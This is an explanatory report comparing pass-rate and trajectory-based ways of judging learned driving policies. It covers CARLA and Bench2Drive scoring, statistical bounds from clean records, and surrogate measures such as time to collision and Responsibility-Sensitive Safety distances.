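# Pass rates and trajectory review in the safety assessment of learned driving policies

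## What is tested when a learned driving policy is accepted

A learned driving policy is a controller that learns, from data or by trial and error, to turn sensor or scene input into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Developers increasingly put such policies into vehicles on public roads, according to the traffic simulation survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). An acceptance test has a stated pass condition, and the decision to approve or release the policy depends on the result.

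The pass condition can concern the task or the trajectory. For the task, the vehicle has to reach the end of its test route without a recorded fault, and the pass rate is the share of runs in which it does so. The trajectory is the vehicle's positions, headings and speeds over time, read together with those of the road users around it. Reviewers examine it to see how the vehicle reached the end, including how near it came to a cyclist and how late it braked.

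### What goes in, what comes out, and what the network shows

Much of the published work concerns "end-to-end" driving, in which developers train the whole chain from sensors to plan for the final driving task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists camera images, laser and radar returns, the vehicle's own speed, detailed maps, route commands and sentences as possible inputs. A public competition runs on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* allows an entrant to use up to eight cameras, two laser scanners and four radars, as well as satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The policy also receives its route as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection".

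Some policies output steering and throttle directly. Most recent ones output a short planned path, which a separate controller converts into steering, throttle and brake. A path is easier to check than a steering angle because an engineer can compare it with the road edge and the positions of other vehicles. The drawback is that the controller's settings also affect how the car drives.

The simplest way to train a policy from examples, as Rahmani and colleagues describe it, is behaviour cloning. The developer collects *N* pairs of a state *s* (what the sensors registered) and an action *a* (what an expert driver did), and adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average mismatch

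$$\frac{d(\pi_\theta(s_1), a_1) + d(\pi_\theta(s_2), a_2) + \dots + d(\pi_\theta(s_N), a_N)}{N}$$

where π is the policy and d measures the distance between its action and the expert's. The sum contains no term for collisions. It also covers only situations that the expert got into, and a policy that has drifted half a metre off the expert's line may be in a situation for which it has no examples.

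A learned driving policy is a large set of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot read from them what the car will do at a given junction. Guan and colleagues note that when developers train all parts of the system together, failures become hard to locate, and the network may rely on a shortcut such as the car's current speed while making little use of the camera images. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that skill on familiar routes does not carry over to rare ones.

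Many networks expose intermediate results, such as a map of detected vehicles, but these may have little influence on the planned path. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) reports this problem in UniAD, a widely cited network that detects objects, predicts their motion and plans a path. UniAD handled detection and prediction well, but its planning stage made little use of either. An inspector who checked only the intermediate results would have missed this. The explanations in words that some newer policies produce can also mislead, since nothing ensures that they match the process that generated the path. The remaining option is to let the policy drive and observe what happens.

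### Open-loop, closed-loop and re-simulation tests

In an open-loop test, the tester gives the policy a stretch of a recorded human drive and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human took. The policy's plan does not affect what happens next in the recording. The test is cheap to run and needs no simulator, but its results can be badly misleading. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a dataset built for perception research, involve trivial straight driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own motion and no images, achieved state-of-the-art distance errors on that dataset. On Bench2Drive's public ranking, where policies have to drive, the same design scores 18.05 out of 100, compared with 42.35 for the camera-based network VAD.

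In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it encounters next. If the car drifts left, the next camera image comes from further left, and the policy has to recover or fail. CARLA supports this fully by rendering new sensor data and moving the other road users at every step. *Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) introduced a set of 220 routes in CARLA, each about 150 metres long and built around one safety-critical situation such as a merge or an emergency stop.

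nuPlan takes its scenes from real traffic. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, announced it with 1,500 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore and a closed-loop simulator. The simulator gives the policy the true positions of other road users in place of camera images, so it tests planning without perception. The nuPlan competition averaged three results, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes: an open-loop score, a closed-loop score with recorded traffic that ignores the test vehicle, and a closed-loop score with traffic that reacts.

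A planner's results depend on how the simulated traffic reacts. In nuPlan's original reactive mode, the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following rule. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with learned drivers and ran the same planners again. The rule-based planners lost the advantage they had in rule-based traffic, and the learned planners improved. Rahmani and colleagues report that simulators, including CARLA, usually move other vehicles with simple rules or replayed recordings, so this dependence is probably widespread.

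A re-simulation score falls between the open-loop and closed-loop methods, and the NAVSIM benchmark made it common. The tester queries the policy once, on real camera images, to get a plan. The simulator then moves the car along this fixed plan for four seconds at ten steps a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. The scene scores zero if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision (the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion).

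The choice of scenes matters as much as the formula. On the unfiltered recordings, a dummy policy that only held its speed and heading scored 79%, and human drivers scored 91%. After the benchmark's makers removed trivial scenes and scenes with faulty labels, the dummy policy scored 22% and the humans 95%.

These methods can rank the same policies differently, and Guan and colleagues give structural reasons for this. An open-loop test scores the policy in situations that a human driver created, whereas in a closed-loop test the situations result from the policy's own driving. Scoring by distance to a recorded path also penalises any other safe path. Re-simulation removes much of that penalty, but the policy cannot correct itself and the other drivers cannot brake, so the survey treats its scores as proxy evidence. Closed-loop simulation allows both, but it does not test the policy in the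 real world.

Newer tools mix features of different kinds of test. NAVSIM's second version adds restarts from disturbed positions. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes HUGSIM as rebuilding recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes in which a policy can drive in closed loop. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that the HUGSIM score is still based on the path the policy predicted, not the path the car drove.

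### One drive, from log to verdict

With the option for additional data switched on, the CARLA simulator's recorder stores the velocities of vehicles and pedestrians, their bounding boxes and the timing of the traffic lights. An hour with 100 vehicles uses around 200 megabytes. This log is enough to reconstruct where each vehicle and pedestrian was, and how fast it was moving, at any moment of the drive. But according to an older edition of CARLA's documentation, a query of the log returns by default only the frames in which the simulator registered an event, such as a collision.

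The CARLA leaderboard's documentation includes the result file of one failed drive. In about 86 seconds, the car covered 25.4% of a 531-metre route, ran a red light, and then strayed from the assigned route. At CARLA's usual 20 frames a second, the drive lasted about 1,700 frames, but the infraction list has only two lines, each with a description and a position.

The red-light entry omits the car's speed, how long the light had been red and whether anyone was crossing. A car that crossed an empty junction just after the light changed would produce the same entry as one that cut in front of a pedestrian at full speed. The file records only the faults on its list. It has fields for collisions, signals, lanes, low speed and delays, but none for near misses, which are encounters without contact in which the remaining distance or time was dangerously small. The simulator also ends a route once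 the car is more than 30 metres off it, so the policy was never tested on the remaining three quarters of this one.

The next figure is the driving score, which is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. The file gives 25.4 × 0.8 = 20.32. (The 0.8 seems to be illustrative, since the formula on the same page gives a factor of about 0.71 for one red light, which would make this route's score about 18.) The driving score doesn't show which kind of infraction occurred. The leaderboard assigns the same coefficient to running a red light as to a timeout, which it imposes when a car stays blocked for more than four minutes. A car that finishes its route scores about 71 if its only infraction is either of these.

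The last reduction turns a route's driving score into a verdict of success or failure. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) explains that Bench2Drive counts a route as a success only if its driving score is 100, and as zero otherwise. Our driver with 20.32 fails, and so does a driver with 71 or 95. Successes are not graded either, so a car that kept a wide distance throughout counts the same as one that missed a parked van by centimetres. The benchmark then averages over routes, so readers can't see which situations the driver failed unless the benchmark's users also publish results by category.

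The same log can also be scored in other ways. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dissatisfied with measures that mainly counted completed routes, scored CARLA drives on distance, lane-centre keeping, weaving and speeding. But scores computed from the trajectory can also be misleading. Bench2Drive's comfort score cuts each drive into one-second pieces and passes a piece if acceleration, jerk and turning rates all stay within limits, so a stationary car always passes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that across eight policies this score correlated with time spent standing still at r = 0.97, so it mostly measured how long a car had been stuck. Because the fault lay in the calculation, they could correct it from the logged trajectories without rerunning any routes, which is a good reason to keep the log.

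Some information about the policy is lost before the log is recorded, because the test grades the policy and its controller together. Bench2Drive's standard controller compares the steering angle implied by the policy's path with the angle toward the next route point, and under certain conditions substitutes the route angle. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the substitution off and repeated the test on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its pass rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy policy that drove at a constant speed toward the route points, with no sensor input, scored 48.57 under the standard controller. Ten routes are few, but a fall as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance, and its original score did not reveal how much it depended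 on the substitution.

### Ranking, release and type approval

A benchmark score is used in three decisions that are easy to confuse. Researchers rank policies to find out which method drives better under fixed conditions. A developer decides whether to release a particular version for a stated use. An authority decides whether to grant type approval, which certifies that a vehicle type meets the rules for sale or use.

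Researchers can rank driving policies without setting a threshold for acceptable driving, because some policy comes first even if all of them drive badly. On the ten-route subset, two of the field's most cited baselines each passed three routes in ten under the standard controller. That is a reasonable basis for comparing research methods, but clearly not for releasing a car. Anyone deciding whether to release a car has to judge the result against the roads, speeds and weather of the intended use. Type approval covers a whole vehicle type, of which the policy is only one part, and the authority sets the conditions.

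Most published results are about ranking policies. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), which proposes a policy that criticises and revises its own plan, is typical. It uses Bench2Drive's driving score and success rate as its main measures of task completion and safety. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the public literature probably over-represents such work and under-represents what companies do before release, including large-scale simulation, fleet monitoring and control over where the vehicle may operate. Benchmark results can still inform a decision to release or approve a policy, but someone has to argue how the results bear on that decision.

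If engineers could prove mathematically that no input within a stated range leads a policy into a collision, that argument would be much shorter and the number of test routes would matter less. Guan and colleagues report that most public papers on end-to-end driving offer empirical improvements, such as better benchmark results or an added emergency brake, but no formal guarantee. They write that formal verification of such large networks remains much less developed than benchmarking, and that public evidence is still "dominated by benchmark performance rather than deployable safety certificates".

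The survey predicts that practical systems will surround the learned planner with monitors that reject dangerous plans. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* describes one such guard, which applies explicit traffic rules to the final driving command and leaves the network unchanged. The survey warns that such filters can hide a planner's weaknesses or bring the car to a standstill, so a test of a guarded policy has to record how often the guard stepped in.

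Without proof that a learned driving policy is safe, people decide whether to accept it based on tests and what they are willing to infer from them. Some would judge the policy by the tasks it completes, and others by its trajectory. A third group would use both, along with further evidence such as a structured safety case and comparison with a reference driver (a model of a competent human in the same situation). They disagree about whether completed routes hide unsafe manoeuvres, whether trajectory scores measure safety at all, and how far any test result holds beyond the runs that produced it.

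## The case for judging by completed tasks

People who share the road with driverless cars want the cars to reach their destinations without hitting anyone or breaking traffic laws. A test that counts completed, fault-free routes directly measures how often the cars do this. Unlike a collision, a quantity that a reviewer computes from the trajectory, such as the smallest distance to a cyclist, needs a further argument to link it to harm.

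Counting outcomes also works for a policy that nobody can inspect, because engineers can count its failures without knowing why it drives as it does.

Before the first run, the tester can write down that the car must reach its destination within the time limit, touch nothing and obey the signals to pass. The developer then knows what the policy has to do, and neither side can change the condition after seeing the result. If an authority has to defend a refusal, it can do so more easily by pointing to a condition it published beforehand.

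Results obtained under the same conditions can also be compared. CARLA describes its leaderboard as a platform for fair and reproducible evaluation. Submitted policies drive predefined routes on the same type of rented computer, with a limit of 20 submissions a month. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for 15 policies on Bench2Drive. The pass rate was 16.36% for UniAD and 70.00% for SparseDriveV2, a planner from 2026, which is equivalent to passing 36 and 154 of 220 routes. A reader can understand this difference without knowing anything about either network.

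### Leaving the manner of driving open

A test of outcomes does not prescribe how to drive, which matters because good drivers differ. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) compares two expert programs that researchers use to generate training data: PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, and Think2Drive, which learned by trial and error. On the same hard-braking scenario in CARLA, they braked at markedly different points along the route. A test that compared every car with one of them would mark the other down.

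Driving that looks better can also be a worse example to learn from. By default, the expert driver PDM-Lite slowed early for a pedestrian who was about to enter its path, even when a parked vehicle still hid the person. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* adjusted it to brake later and rather sharply, stopping about four metres from the pedestrian. The adjusted expert hit pedestrians no more often than before, and policies trained on its drives had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions. The paper suggests that these policies learned better because the pedestrian was clearly visible in the camera image when the braking began. This result comes from training in a simulator and doesn't show that late braking is safe on a road. But many reviewers would prefer the early braking, so a preference about style can favour the policy with more collisions.

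Similarity to a recorded drive is also a poor guide to how well a policy drives. Wang and colleagues compared the distance between planned and recorded paths with the closed-loop driving scores of seven policies. UniAD's plans were closest to the recordings, so choosing by distance would have selected it, yet it had the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation between distance and driving score was −0.36 (p = 0.43), though seven policies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

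### Route completion, success rate and driving score

Route completion is the percentage of the planned distance that the car covered. If the car drove $d_i$ metres of a route of length $L_i$, then

$$RC_i = 100 \times \frac{d_i}{L_i}.$$

The success rate over $n$ routes is

$$SR = 100 \times \frac{\text{routes completed without an infraction}}{n}.$$

For the driving score, each infraction $j$ on route $i$ has a factor $p_{ij}$ below 1, and

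$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_j p_{ij}.$$

Bench2Drive's factors include 0.50 for colliding with a pedestrian, 0.60 for colliding with a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. They match those in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which also gives 0.65 for hitting a static object and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

Suppose four policies drive the same route. The first completes it but hits another vehicle and runs a red light, so it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The second drives faultlessly until it stops for good at 40% of the distance, so it scores 40. The third hits a pedestrian but completes the route, so it scores 50. The fourth passes within centimetres of a cyclist and also completes the route, but it scores 100 because there is no penalty for a near miss.

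Hardly anyone would release the third policy over the second, but an acceptance test does not have to use the driving score. Bench2Drive's success rate already fails the first three policies, since any infraction fails the run. Judging by completed tasks therefore does not mean tolerating collisions on the way. The success rate does not distinguish infractions by severity, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of biases in closed-loop driving, also notes. This matters less for acceptance than for research, since hitting a pedestrian and running a red light are both reasons to reject a policy.

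The fourth policy is a harder case because it passes the test. A defender of pass rates can reply that a dangerous habit will eventually produce a collision, which the test will then detect. Suppose that one in every hundred of these tight passes ends in contact. Over 220 runs that each include such a pass, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99²²⁰, or about 89%. If only five of the runs include one, the chance falls to about 5%. The reply therefore works only if the test repeats the dangerous situation many times.

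### Why the terms are multiplied

*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving with networks that process both images and language, multiplies a route term, a safety term and an efficiency term so that progress along the route cannot by itself mask unsafe or inefficient driving. A car that drove the whole route efficiently but had a safety term of zero would score zero under this formula, whereas a plain average would give it a score of two thirds.

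Because the score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor for each infraction, a policy can score higher on a long route by stopping early than by finishing. Suppose a policy would commit ten evenly spaced infractions over a full route, each with a factor of 0.70. If it stops after 30% of the distance, it has committed three infractions and scores 30 × 0.70³ = 10.3. If it completes the route, it scores 100 × 0.70¹⁰ = 2.8, even though its rate of infractions is the same.

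Entrants noticed. According to CARLA, they worked out that the best way to a high score was to end the simulation after a certain part of the route. In March 2025 the leaderboard changed its formula. Each infraction now has a coefficient $c_j$, and the penalty for a route with $m_j$ infractions of type $j$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j m_j}.$$

Under this rule, the policy with ten infractions, each now with a coefficient of 0.40, scores 30 / 2.2 = 13.6 if it stops early and 100 / 5 = 20 if it finishes. If the infraction rate is constant, driving further always raises the score. The table lists the old factors beside the new coefficients. The last column gives the score for a completed route with one infraction of that type.

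| Infraction | Factor, version 2.0 | Coefficient, version 2.1 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
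| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 |

A single infraction lowers the score about as much as before, and a combination lowers it less. The drive with a vehicle collision and a red light now scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 47.6, up from 42, while the clean stop at 40% still scores 40.

This history supports both sides of the dispute. Entrants optimised their scores at the expense of driving well, as people tend to do when a ranking depends on a number. But because the formula was public, others could find its flaws and the organisers could fix them. A panel of reviewers with inconsistent standards for good driving would be harder to correct.

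### Scores under different protocols

A driving score is hard to interpret without knowing the rules used to compute it. Wang and colleagues describe two sets of rules used for Bench2Drive. The CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 for each instance of driving too slowly. Bench2Drive's own protocol instead counts slow driving toward a separate efficiency figure and has a looser time limit. Hydra-NeXt, a planner from 2025, scores 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

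The gap arises because CARLA checks the car's speed against nearby traffic at every quarter of the route, and each check can multiply the score by as little as 0.70. A car that hits nothing and obeys every signal but gets the full penalty at all four checks scores 100 × 0.70⁴ = 24. Whether that is fair depends on what the test is for. A car that crawls along a main road is a nuisance and possibly a hazard, but most people would rank it above one that hit a pedestrian and scored 50.

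The choice of rules can also change how policies rank. In the tables that Wang and colleagues compiled, VAD leads UniAD by 39.42 to 37.72 under the CARLA protocol, but UniAD leads VAD by 45.81 to 42.35 under Bench2Drive's. Both gaps are smaller than the spread of about 5 points that the same paper reports when one policy is rerun with different random seeds, so the reversal may be partly noise. Most published scores come from a single evaluation, and a difference of two or three points between them is weak evidence that one policy drives better than another.

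Route length has a much larger effect. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports results for TransFuser++, a policy trained on PDM-Lite's drives. Its driving score was 84.21 on Bench2Drive's short routes and 5.6 on the secret test routes of CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0. It completed only 11.8% of the distance on the secret routes on average, yet came second in its track of the 2024 competition. The leaderboard's public routes average between 8 and 13 kilometres and contain around 100 scenarios each, while a Bench2Drive route contains one. The secret routes were also in a town that the policy had not seen.

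The case for fixing the pass condition in advance still holds, but the condition has to specify the protocol, its version, the routes and the number of repetitions. "A driving score above 70" is not specific enough, because Hydra-NeXt meets or misses that threshold depending on how it is evaluated.

### What a clean record proves

A count of passes supports an exact statistical claim, which few trajectory scores can offer. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that the policy fails a run. If the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

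$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy passes all 220 Bench2Drive routes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such routes is below about 1.4%. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Passing all ten routes in Bench2Drive's subset would only show that the failure rate is below about 26%. Even the dummy policy that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested passed two of those ten routes, only one fewer than UniAD and VAD.

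One failure in 220 runs raises the bound to about 2.2%, so a developer who wants the original 1.4% after a single failure needs roughly 350 runs. For now, this case is hypothetical on Bench2Drive. PDM-Lite, which reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, passes 92.27% of the routes. It fails 17, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 11%. In the results collected by Wang and colleagues, no policy that drives from sensors passes more than 71.4%.

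The derivation assumes independent runs, and repeating a route does not guarantee them. In the hard-braking comparison, PDM-Lite produced an identical speed profile in all three of its runs, so the second and third added no information. Think2Drive's speed varied between runs by about 3 metres per second on average, so its repeats gave some information about chance on that route but none about other routes. Different routes can also be too similar to count as independent. Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 kinds of scenario, an average of five each. If a policy always passed or failed all five together, the 220 results would contain only as much information as 44, and the bound on its failure rate after passing every route would be 6.6%.

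Repeated attempts also weaken the claim. A policy with a true failure rate of 1.4% has roughly a 5% chance of passing 220 independent runs. If the developer submits 20 versions, the monthly limit on CARLA's leaderboard, and none is better than this, the chance that at least one passes every run is about 64%. The tester therefore has to choose the version before the test and count every attempt.

The bound also applies only to the conditions the tester drew the runs from. Every Bench2Drive route includes a hazard, so testers cannot convert a failure rate per route into a rate per kilometre of ordinary traffic. The figure can also become obsolete when conditions change. To support a claim about a city, the tester has to sample routes, weather and traffic in the proportions the car will meet there.

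### From test routes to road deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to public roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need some 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they put the vehicles into use.

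The difficulty in their figures comes from the rarity of deaths, though the figures are often cited against mileage testing in general. Injuries are about 70 times as common, at 77 per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matched that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take the same 100 cars about two months. Pass counts can therefore support claims about frequent, less serious outcomes within a practical test programme.

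Simulated miles are far cheaper than road miles, and a developer could in principle run hundreds of millions of them. The same arithmetic would apply, but the result would describe deaths in the simulator, and someone would have to show that the simulator produces fatal situations as often as the road does. Kalra and Paddock also assume that the failure rate stays constant while the miles accumulate. If a developer retrains the policy halfway through, the count restarts from zero unless there is a good argument that the earlier miles still apply to the new version.

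## The case for judging the trajectory: distances, times and rules

The case for judging the trajectory starts from the fact that fatal crashes are too rare to count in a practical road test. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of measures of danger in traffic, points out that a tester who treats only accidents as unsafe has very few cases, so the estimate has a large statistical variance. Near misses are more common, and recording them lets a tester learn from drives that a pass rate counts simply as successes.

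In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) took Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument further. They started from one death per million hours of human driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of testing is about 30 billion miles. That figure is, if anything, too low, since a policy with exactly the target death rate would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a death.

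A clean record can also depend on other people. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* that some cars keep a wide margin throughout a drive, while others avoid contact only because the road users around them respond favourably. A policy that turns across an oncoming car passes if that driver brakes hard, even though the same turn would have caused a crash with a less attentive driver. The trajectories of both cars show which one braked.

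Measuring the margin also reveals a dangerous habit sooner. A test with only a few close passes of a cyclist will probably produce no collision, but a reviewer who measures the distance can see the problem on the first pass. Testers can also search for failures by changing a scenario in whichever direction shrinks the margin. With only a yes-or-no result, they can't tell which changes bring the car closer to a collision until the first crash.

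### Measures of time and braking

Surrogate safety measures are quantities that reviewers compute from trajectories to indicate how close a drive without a crash came to having one. For example, in two drives a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) follows another at 10 m/s (36 km/h). When reviewers measure the gap, it is 20 metres in one drive and 5 metres in the other, and the cars don't collide in either.

Hayward introduced time to collision (TTC) in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the most used measure of its kind. For a follower at constant speed $v_r$ behind a slower lead car at constant speed $v_f$, with a gap $d$,

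$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f}.$$

The closing speed is 5 m/s, so TTC is 4 seconds at 20 metres and 1 second at 5 metres. If the follower is no faster than the lead car, TTC is infinite. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 2 metres between them therefore have an infinite TTC, although light braking by the lead car could cause a crash. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* also warns that TTC becomes much less valid at intersections under most methods of predicting the cars' motion.

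TTC changes from moment to moment, so a reviewer has to reduce it to one figure per drive. The minimum gives a brief dip the same score as a long spell of tailgating at the same TTC. Time-exposed TTC is the number of seconds spent below a limit, and time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below it TTC falls. Suppose the limit is 1.5 seconds and TTC stays at 1 second for 0.2 seconds in one drive and for 3 seconds in another. The minimum is 1 second in both drives, but the time-integrated values are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

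Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. If the first road user leaves the shared patch of road at $t_{exit}$ and the second enters it at $t_{entry}$, then

$$PET = t_{entry} - t_{exit}.$$

If a cyclist clears the patch at 12.0 seconds and the car arrives at 13.2, PET is 1.2 seconds. The reviewer reads both times from the log and needs no prediction. But PET does not measure speed or effort, so it is 1.2 seconds whether the car arrived at walking pace or at 50 km/h, and whether or not the cyclist had to sprint. PET does not apply to the car-following example, which has no crossing point.

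Required deceleration, also known as the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), is the braking that the follower needs. If the lead car holds its speed and the follower brakes at once, it has to lose the closing speed within the gap:

$$DRAC = \frac{(v_r - v_f)^2}{2d}.$$

This gives 25/40 = 0.625 m/s² at 20 metres and 25/10 = 2.5 m/s² at 5 metres. Dividing each figure by the maximum braking the road allows gives the fraction of available braking that the follower needs, and the remainder is its reserve. On a surface that allows only 2 m/s², the follower at 5 metres needs 1.25 times the available braking, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

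The result changes much more if the lead car brakes too. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) computed required deceleration assuming that all other vehicles suddenly slow at 3.4 m/s². If the lead car in the example does so until it stops, the follower needs about 3.2 m/s² at 20 metres and 5.9 m/s² at 5 metres. In that study, the planner that moved traffic through the intersection more efficiently also had clearly more critical DRAC and PET values. The study treats these as qualitative trends only, but a count of completed crossings would have shown only the gain in efficiency.

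### The safe distance in RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of traffic rules in mathematical form. The rules cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident when the driver can do so without causing another.

The rule for following another car assumes a bounded worst case. The lead car may brake at up to $a_{max,brake}$. The follower needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a_{max,accel}$, and then brakes at $a_{min,brake}$ or harder. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents contact under these assumptions:

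$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{max,accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{max,accel})^2}{2a_{min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max,brake}}\right]_+$$

The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the lead car needs to stop. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 and lead braking of 8, the example gives

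$$7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 6.25 = 33.5 \text{ metres}.$$

These parameters are illustrative, as is the TTC limit of 1.5 seconds below.

| Measure | Gap of 20 m | Gap of 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 4 s | 1 s |
| Required deceleration, lead car holds its speed | 0.625 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Required deceleration, lead car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
| Shortfall from the RSS distance of 33.5 m | 13.5 m | 28.5 m |

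Both drives fail under RSS, but only the one with the 5-metre gap fails a TTC limit of 1.5 seconds. TTC is calculated as if neither car will change speed, while the RSS distance allows for the lead car suddenly braking hard.

RSS is attractive because it comes with a proof. Before the follower can hit the lead car, the gap has to fall below the safe distance. At that point the follower must make a "proper response", which means keeping within the acceleration limit during the response time and then braking at the required rate until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe distance is long enough for this manoeuvre, so the episode ends without contact. The next episode also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies for the rest of the drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, describes the aim as rules that,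 if followed, guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

When the gap between two cars falls below the safe distance, a reviewer needs the log from the seconds before and after, not just a single value, to decide who is at fault. Under RSS, if the lead car has just cut in recklessly, that car is responsible, and the reviewer judges the follower by how it responded.

Advocates of trajectory review disagree about whether near misses predict accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that "almost accidents" predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases, which is one reason they criticise counting disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver takes over. Their argument for RSS relies on the proof instead. The argument for a TTC limit depends on near misses predicting accidents, which researchers can test by comparing measures such as TTC with recorded collisions.

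### Rules with a margin

Engineers can express a much wider range of requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with several objectives, builds its formulas from conditions of the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these conditions into rules.

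Each rule has a robustness value, which measures by how much the car kept or broke it. For a single condition, the robustness is $f$ itself. "Always" takes the smallest value in the time window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two values. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) interprets a large positive value as keeping the rule by a wide margin, a value near zero as borderline, and a negative value as a violation.

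*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) writes the RSS condition as an inequality: the gap has to exceed the safe distance. The robustness at the moment of interest is therefore the gap minus the safe distance. In the drive with the 20-metre gap it is

$$20 - 33.5 = -13.5 \text{ metres}.$$

If the follower now brakes at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds while the lead car holds its speed, the gap after one second is 16.25 metres and the safe distance is 23.0, so the robustness is about −6.8. After two seconds both cars travel at 10 m/s, the gap is 15 metres and the safe distance is 14.1, so the robustness is +0.9. The drive scores −13.5 under the rule "always keep the safe distance", but it scores +0.9 and passes under the rule "regain the safe distance within two seconds".

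The recording has to be long enough for the rule, as *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) notes in its definition of robustness. If the log of this drive stopped after one second, nobody could tell whether the car regained its distance in time. A combined rule takes the smaller of two robustness values, so the tester first has to put their units on a common scale. With a 5-metre gap, for example, the TTC rule has a robustness of −0.5 seconds and the RSS rule has −28.5 metres.

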